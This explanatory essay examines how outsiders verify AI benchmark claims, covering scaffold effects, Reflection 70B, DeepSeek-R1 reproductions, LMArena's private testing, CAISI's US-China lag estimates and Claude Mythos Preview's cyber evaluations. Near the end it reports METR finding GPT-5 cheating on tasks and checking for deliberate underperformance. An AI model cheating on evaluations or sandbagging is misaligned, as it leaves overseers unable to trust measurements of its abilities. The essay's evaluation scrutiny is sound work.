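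Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has badly inflated a score, and an outsider's rerun comes out ten points lower. A gap like that might appear 90% of the time if the score was inflated, and 30% of the time if the score was honest but the outsider's set-up was untested. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the reader's belief that the score was inflated rises to 25%. If the outsider had first reproduced known scores for comparable models, an honest score might lead to such a gap only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be 18, and the belief would rise to 67%. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows why careful evaluators reproduce a known score first.

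The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the US government's CAISI, repeated a developer's own results before ranking models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives results for three OpenAI models with both OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and the plain scaffold CAIS uses for every developer's models.

| Model | OpenAI's reported score (%) | CAIS with Codex (%) | CAIS with the plain scaffold (%) |
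|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |

CAIS came within 4 points of OpenAI's figures when it used Codex, but fell 7 to 16 points short with the plain scaffold. Without the Codex runs, a reader might have blamed OpenAI for the whole gap. The plain scaffold did not lower the scores of Anthropic's models in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on it, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. As a result, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4 points on the developers' own figures but trails it by 6 on the plain scaffold.

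A set-up that works for one model can fail on the next, for example if it drops M2's reasoning. Evaluators also improve their set-ups. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a major upgrade of its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. Anyone who had used the older scores to accuse a developer of exaggeration would have been blaming the developer partly for weaknesses in Epoch's scaffold.

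A successful rerun is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a faulty set-up is unlikely to match the developer's score by accident. But it confirms only the score, and contamination inflates an outsider's result as much as the developer's. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised switching from that benchmark to SWE-bench Pro because of growing contamination. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard showed eight leading models scoring between 93% and 97% on a single scaffold. Such scores are easy to replicate but no longer distinguish the models much.

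The same number in two companies' announcements isn't a replication either. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the tables that four developers published with new models in one week. Google's table gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but Google had copied the figure from Anthropic. Meta's table gave the same model 68.3%. On another test, AutomationBench, Meta gave Opus 5 a score of 50.3%, nearly twice the 26.9% that Anthropic claimed. Meta had no reason to inflate a rival's score, so the two figures most likely came from different set-ups or different versions of the test.

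### What downloadable weights add

Before judging a rerun, a reader needs to know that the outside tester used the same model as the developer. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can be sure of this. OpenAI let users of its older models specify a version, but *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such versions eventually disappear and that researchers can't inspect them while they are available. With downloaded weights, two laboratories can confirm that they have the same file, test it on their own machines with private questions, and repeat the test years later. Differences in hardware can still alter the outputs slightly.

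Even so, a developer's result can be accurate for its own service but not entirely for the model that people can download. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to use vLLM, a free program for running models, to match the tool-calling performance of Moonshot's Kimi K2. In the test, K2 made about 1,290 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service, while the downloaded model at first made 218. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn. After several fixes, made with help from Moonshot's engineers, the count reached roughly 1,000. Part of the remaining gap came from software on Moonshot's service, not included in the download, that stops the model calling tools it hasn't been given.

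Moonshot AI found that such gaps between hosts were widespread. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a set of tests with reference scores, so that users can tell a badly hosted model from a weak one. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The tests help find faulty hosts, but an outsider who adjusts a set-up until it matches Moonshot's scores can't then use it to check those scores independently. To do that, the outsider needs to calibrate the set-up on a different model.

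### Reflection 70B

One episode in 2024 involved almost all of these problems. On September 5, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. He called it "the world's top open-source model", according to VentureBeat (2024). Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported that the released weights did no better than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload had damaged the weights, VentureBeat reported.

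Artificial Analysis then tested a private version through an interface. This version did much better, though not as well as Shumer had claimed, and the company could not verify which model it was testing. According to the statement Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, a later upload of the weights again did significantly worse than the private version. Users also noticed replies that seemed to refer to Anthropic's Claude, and some suspected that the interface was passing their questions to Claude.

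Sahil Chaudhary's company had supplied the training data, and Shumer was an investor in it. In October Chaudhary published the weights, the data, the code and an apology. He had found a bug in the evaluation code. With the bug fixed, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, while the MMLU score rose by a point. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024).

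Chaudhary denied using Claude, but one sceptic pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model that gave the same odd replies. The released weights let outsiders show within days that something was wrong, but they could not determine what had been running behind the private interface because they had no copy of it.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came with a claim about method that many groups tried to reproduce. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions written by people. To show this, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from its general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded those that were correct and properly formatted. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to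 its advantage:

> advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and format is ignored, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 went through more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

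DeepSeek released the weights and outlined the method but withheld the training data and the full recipe (Fortune, 2025). A later revision of the paper includes many of the missing settings, but not the data.

The best-known attempt to fill the gaps came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its *Open-R1* update, written two weeks after R1's release, calls matching DeepSeek's scores the first step in reproduction. The team retested six small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. According to the *Open R1* code repository, the team's scores on AIME, a math competition, ranged from 7 points below DeepSeek's to about 2 above. The team considered the results a match because AIME has only 30 problems and DeepSeek had not specified how many answers per problem it averaged.

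Hugging Face then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 350,000 pieces of reasoning generated by R1. The model scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, but 89.0% on MATH-500, another mathematics test, where DeepSeek's model scored 93.5%. This confirmed that a small model can learn to reason from R1's outputs. It couldn't confirm how R1 itself had learned to reason, because the training data came from R1. The project's next two steps were to reproduce R1-Zero and then the full training process, but its repository lists only the first step as complete, in May 2025.

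Other groups tested the reinforcement learning directly. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the "aha moment", when a model in training begins to stop and reconsider its work. It used a model with 3 billion weights and cost under $30. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the core of TinyZero's code was 300 lines long.

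*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) lists 15 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that outsiders trained with reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 129,000 problems, and ByteDance's DAPO, trained on 17,000, were among the largest. The groups used several different learning algorithms, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of DeepSeek's algorithm. But the 15 are not fully independent confirmations, because at least three started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Benchmark questions had also leaked into several of the open datasets used for fine-tuning, and only two of the fine-tuning projects in the survey reported removing them properly.

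Nobody on the list worked at R1's scale. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest of these models, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Its pre-training data also included a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. According to the R1 paper, this helped the model produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Without access to that data, outsiders can't tell how much of R1's skill reinforcement learning created and how much it brought out of the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the human-like style of R1's reasoning, which may come largely from how DeepSeek filtered and corrected its examples. These small runs on different data also couldn't test what R1 cost to train.

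## How independent benchmarks measure a model against its rivals

Rerunning a developer's benchmarks can confirm its scores, but it can't show whether the model is as good as its rivals in general, because the developer picked the benchmarks and may have trained the model with them in mind. Independent evaluators try to avoid this problem by choosing their own tests, running every model under the same conditions and keeping some of the tasks secret. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report.

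### Why public tests lose their value

Contamination is hard to prevent once a benchmark's questions are online. Developers can filter out exact copies of the questions, but paraphrases and discussions of the answers are harder to find.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without any questions leaking, by training it on similar tasks. The score then rises faster than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field has "a much clearer playbook" for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

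Even a clean benchmark stops distinguishing the leading models once they get nearly everything right. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, scores on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025, a school mathematics test, ranged from 58% for DeepSeek's R1 to 92% for GPT-5. By May 2026, all four models in the V4 evaluation scored between 90% and 100%, a range of three problems. A developer that reports only saturated benchmarks can truthfully say its model matches the leaders, even if it trails them on harder tests.

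### The Leaderboard Illusion

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, seemed to avoid these problems because its users write the questions. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena then finds the ratings that best fit the votes, assuming that one model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on data from about 2 million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that LMArena let a few large developers test many unreleased variants in private, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

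Private testing also gave those developers more of the users' questions and votes to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a developer could climb the rankings by learning what LMArena's users ask and prefer, though it doesn't show how much any company gained this way.

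Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on LMArena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Their stake is a reason to check the counts, which LMArena was in a position to correct.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a high LMArena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. LMArena promised to update its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the released model to its rankings, where the model placed far lower.

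That promise addressed the mismatch between the tested model and the released one. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer. LMArena was still hosting unreleased models under code names later in 2025. As long as a developer can choose which of those to launch, readers need to know how many it tested.

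### The price of secret questions

Held-out benchmarks guard against tuning as well as contamination, but outsiders can't check them for faulty questions or biased scoring. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods, including LMArena and companies that write their own private tests.

The questions don't stay perfectly secret either. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to someone else's machines. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled and reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. American developers therefore had more opportunity than Chinese ones to see CAISI's private tasks. There is no evidence that any of them used this advantage, and the terms of service may forbid it.

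### Two true scores for one model

Different scaffolds can produce very different scores even when the questions are secret. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, uses a standard scaffold that gives every model the same minimal interface and lets each model decide which notes to keep between moves.

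GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this scaffold. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, which the model keeps when customers use it. OpenAI reported that its scores tripled when the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

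ARC Prize later adopted both approaches, and now publishes and labels both kinds of result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that the next model's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapter to do so. With the standard scaffold, it scored 70.3%.

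Both numbers are correct. The 100% shows that the model can solve these games with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is what a customer would want to know. The 70.3% is the figure to compare with rivals that ran on the standard scaffold. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would credit the new model with some of the adapter's effect, since on the standard scaffold the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. Similar settings only tripled Sol's scores, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

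### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. These are its results for V4 and two American models, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
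| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

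On the last six benchmarks, V4 is about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and beats it on four. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own report. On the first three, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. The disagreement between the two-month and eight-month estimates is therefore mostly about how much those three benchmarks should count.

#### From scores to odds

CAISI combines the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the two determine the chance of success:

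> P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so the ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. It then put the abilities on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

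GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving any given task should be 3^(460 ÷ 200), or about 12 times as high. CAISI's July report describes the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, which would make the ratio 14. Using the May rule:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

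The same difference in ability barely affects scores on easy tasks but greatly affects them on hard ones, so models look alike on saturated benchmarks. The difference also looks smaller when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 90% chance of solving each task in half the benchmark and a 10% chance on each of the rest. It would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 79%, and the odds implied by those averages differ by a factor of less than four. The averages are close to the real ones on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

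The results on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience fit the statistical model less well. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by only 7 points on the first and 5 on the second, though neither has saturated either test. A single ability score can't show that an AI model does well on some kinds of task and badly on others, so V4's 800 is a compromise between its stronger and weaker results.

#### From odds to months

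To measure the lag, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American models that set a new national record and another through the Chinese models that did the same, and finds the lines about eight months apart. V4 also scores about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, describes the slopes of CAISI's lines as similar, which would mean that China was neither catching up nor falling further behind.

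The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, amounts to about half a month of lag. A different choice of benchmarks could easily matter more, since a 100-point change in V4's score would change the lag by nearly two months.

### How far to trust the eight months

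CAISI's evaluation may be biased because a government agency was judging a foreign rival. When CAISI released an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter suggested that V4 was well tuned for public benchmarks but less generally capable. The commenter also offered a less charitable explanation, that American models came out ahead on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

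The less charitable reading fits PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, but not ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize wrote and controls. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by just as much on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well.

Choosing the benchmarks in advance doesn't prevent the set from favoring one side. CAISI already knew where DeepSeek was likely to struggle, because NIST reported that CAISI's September 2025 evaluation had found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The weighting also matters. The five domains count equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Going by the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 did badly carry half the weight. An evaluator who weighted all nine equally would give those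 three a third of the weight and would probably find a shorter lag.

CAISI's setup may also have lowered V4's scores. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so the model was probably configured correctly. But GPQA only tests question answering, so matching that score doesn't show that V4 worked properly with the scaffold CAISI used for hacking and programming. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and budget. The ARC-AGI-2 result is again the most convincing, since those puzzles don't require tools.

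The statistics are a smaller concern. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and their uncertainty clearer. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, are more cautious. They simulated 18,000 conditions and found that methods that can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when there are few models or when abilities are unevenly distributed. CAISI had only 35 models, though it used the simplest version of item response theory, which has the fewest quantities to estimate. No plausible error of this kind would put V4 level with GPT-5.5, but one could change the order of models that are close together.

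A separate objection to CAISI's cost comparison is that it left out the expensive American models that would have made V4 look like a bargain. To find an American model to compare with V4, CAISI removed those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 still cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published that result even though it had said the opposite about DeepSeek's models the year before, which counts in favour of its honesty.

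The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark tables, not DeepSeek's own claim, and the evidence above makes it hard to believe that V4 was only two months behind across the board. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests. It also reports that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, in internal tests of V4 as an agent. The actual disagreement is over whether V4 trails by about five months or eight.

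### Other estimates of the gap between the United States and China

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on V4 | Reasoning benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Z.ai's model and the American model it matched | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
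| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI on V4, May 2026 | Lines fitted to Chinese and American models | About 8 months |

Some of these estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over several years, while its four-month figure covers only early 2026 and compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the equivalent figure in October 2025 was three months.

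The tests also differ. CAISI used nearly the same method for its two estimates, but they still differ. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on every benchmark they shared except the hacking challenges, where it led by seven. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5. One likely reason is that CAISI's July analysis left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests. The omission helped GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, so it doesn't look like an attempt to favour American ones, but it shows how much a single benchmark can affect an estimate.

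CAISI's July evaluation repeated one of the main findings about V4. GLM-5.2 also did relatively worse on CAISI's private programming test than on a public one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public test, SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75%, 12 points below Opus 4.8. On the private test, PortBench, it scored 42%, 19 points below Opus 4.8 and well below the older Opus 4.6. Tuning to public tests would explain why two Chinese models from different companies show this pattern, but so would a real weakness at the kind of work PortBench requires.

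Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index that also uses item response theory, but it estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each task. Artificial Analysis has simply averaged scores across benchmarks. An average ranks the models and gives the gap between them in points, but it doesn't directly show how many months one model is behind another, and saturated benchmarks make the gap look smaller.

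Evaluators also differ in how they convert a gap in scores into a lag in time. A trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading model, so scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: measure from the next leading model above it, measure from the next one below it, or fit smooth lines and compare those. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was therefore five months measured from the model above it and eight months measured from the model below.

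Even Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on how points are converted into months. The figure is based on an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point rise would take about seven months.

The most optimistic assessments of China's position do not state the gap in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the Index's figure as 2.7%. The previous year's Index measured this gap with LMArena ratings. If the new figure is also based on those ratings, the percentage means very little, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would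 shrink the percentage without changing how often one model beats another. On a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of its contests. That is a small advantage in a vote on everyday questions, but the leader could still have a large advantage on difficult programming tasks.

A small percentage difference in score can also represent a lot of time between models. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores only 5.5% higher than GPT-5. This helps reconcile two headlines from autumn 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at a record low of around 3%. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

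For the first half of 2026, most of the evidence fits a range of four to eight months. The longer estimates deserve somewhat more weight because they rest partly on tasks that developers were less able to prepare for. However, CAISI's own July result is a reason not to treat eight months as exact.

Any such figure also depends on which models the evaluator can access. CAISI's July comparison included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. It scored 80% on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. Ordinary outsiders had no access to these versions, so they could not have repeated that part of the test.

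## Checking models that outsiders cannot run

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was "a leap" in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Nobody else could rerun Anthropic's tests or try new ones. The public had to rely on a few testers with access, published scores, and the vulnerabilities the model found, once someone had fixed them.

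### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One kind is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to get into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

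The other kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. If Opus 4.6 were just as likely to finish, Mythos would still get all three successes in the two models' 20 attempts about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a lead than the first full completion because it uses every attempt.

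The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. Some commentary went much further. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin described the model as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdrew that description in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, but still thought the model warranted a major response.

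### Why a test gives only a lower bound

When a model completes a task, the tester learns that it can. When it fails, the tester learns only that it didn't succeed with that scaffold, that budget and that number of attempts. If ability means the best score that any set-up could draw out of the model, then:

> ability ≥ the highest score anyone has measured

AISI's results show how loose this bound can be. AISI capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap. AISI expects a higher cap would have raised the score. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

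Extra attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A tester who sees ten failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 26% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level.

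The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's word, since the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

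A lower bound on a model's ability is enough to support a claim that it is capable, but no number of failed attempts can establish the upper bound needed to show that it is not dangerous. Evaluators can reduce the chance that they have missed an ability by trying several scaffolds and raising the budget until scores level off, which had not happened in AISI's tests.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

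Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates discovering software vulnerabilities from exploiting them, the two skills in Anthropic's claim. To measure exploitation, which means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicted (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months).

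Epoch took scores from leaderboards, developers' reports and published charts instead of running Mythos Preview itself, and some of those scores came from Anthropic. Four tests account for much of the jump. One was AISI's ranges, but Anthropic wrote and ran another, SCONE-Bench, and reported that the model exploited every vulnerability it was tested on. For a third, ExploitBench, Epoch could download full records of other models' runs, but for Mythos Preview it had only the results on the benchmark's website.

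Epoch also had to set a maximum score for the fourth test, ExploitGym, because ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities could be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch treated 65% as full marks and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The model's lead over the trend is uncertain, but even the bottom of the interval is three months.

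#### Two models with one name

GPT-5.5 seemed just as good as Mythos, so many people doubted that Mythos was a leap. On April 30, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone.

Epoch explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development) and the much stronger version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Some evaluators had tested the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. AISI's results changed markedly with the version. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but according to Epoch, AISI later reported that the April version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all of theirs. Several benchmarks in the early comparisons were also nearly saturated,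 which hid the difference.

Testers of a withheld model have no files to compare, so they have to take the developer's word for which version they were given.

### More flaws found, with more money

Epoch could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it counted the vulnerabilities that organisations using Mythos Preview had reported. High-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

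These counts can't separate a better model from a bigger search, because:

> vulnerabilities found = spending on the search × vulnerabilities found per dollar

May's count was 3.6 times the baseline. The organisations could have reached it by searching 3.6 times as hard, even if the new model was no better at finding flaws than the old ones. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they probably did search much more. In a fair test, an older model and Mythos Preview would get the same code and the same budget, and reviewers would judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

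Wiblin estimates that security fixes to Mozilla's Firefox browser ran at about 25 a month in 2025 and rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when new tooling ran Claude Opus 4.6. They reached 423 in April, and he attributes roughly 230 of those to the tooling running Mythos. He concludes that the tooling and the model both mattered a great deal. That's plausible, but his comparison doesn't hold spending constant.

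#### One vulnerability in curl

The least impressive result came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained that he never got access to the model, so someone who had it scanned curl and sent him the report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. (Epoch counts four false alarms.) Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

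Epoch took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries make the scan look less conclusive, because curl evidently had many vulnerabilities left to find in May. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan found 18 more, one of them 25 years old, so it was in the code that Mythos scanned. In October Stenberg's blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), announced fixes for another 22, including one of high severity. The single vulnerability from the scan is a lower bound on what the model could find in curl, since nobody has reported what more scans or a larger budget would have produced. It is still evidence against the idea that one pass by Mythos Preview exposes every vulnerability in the code.

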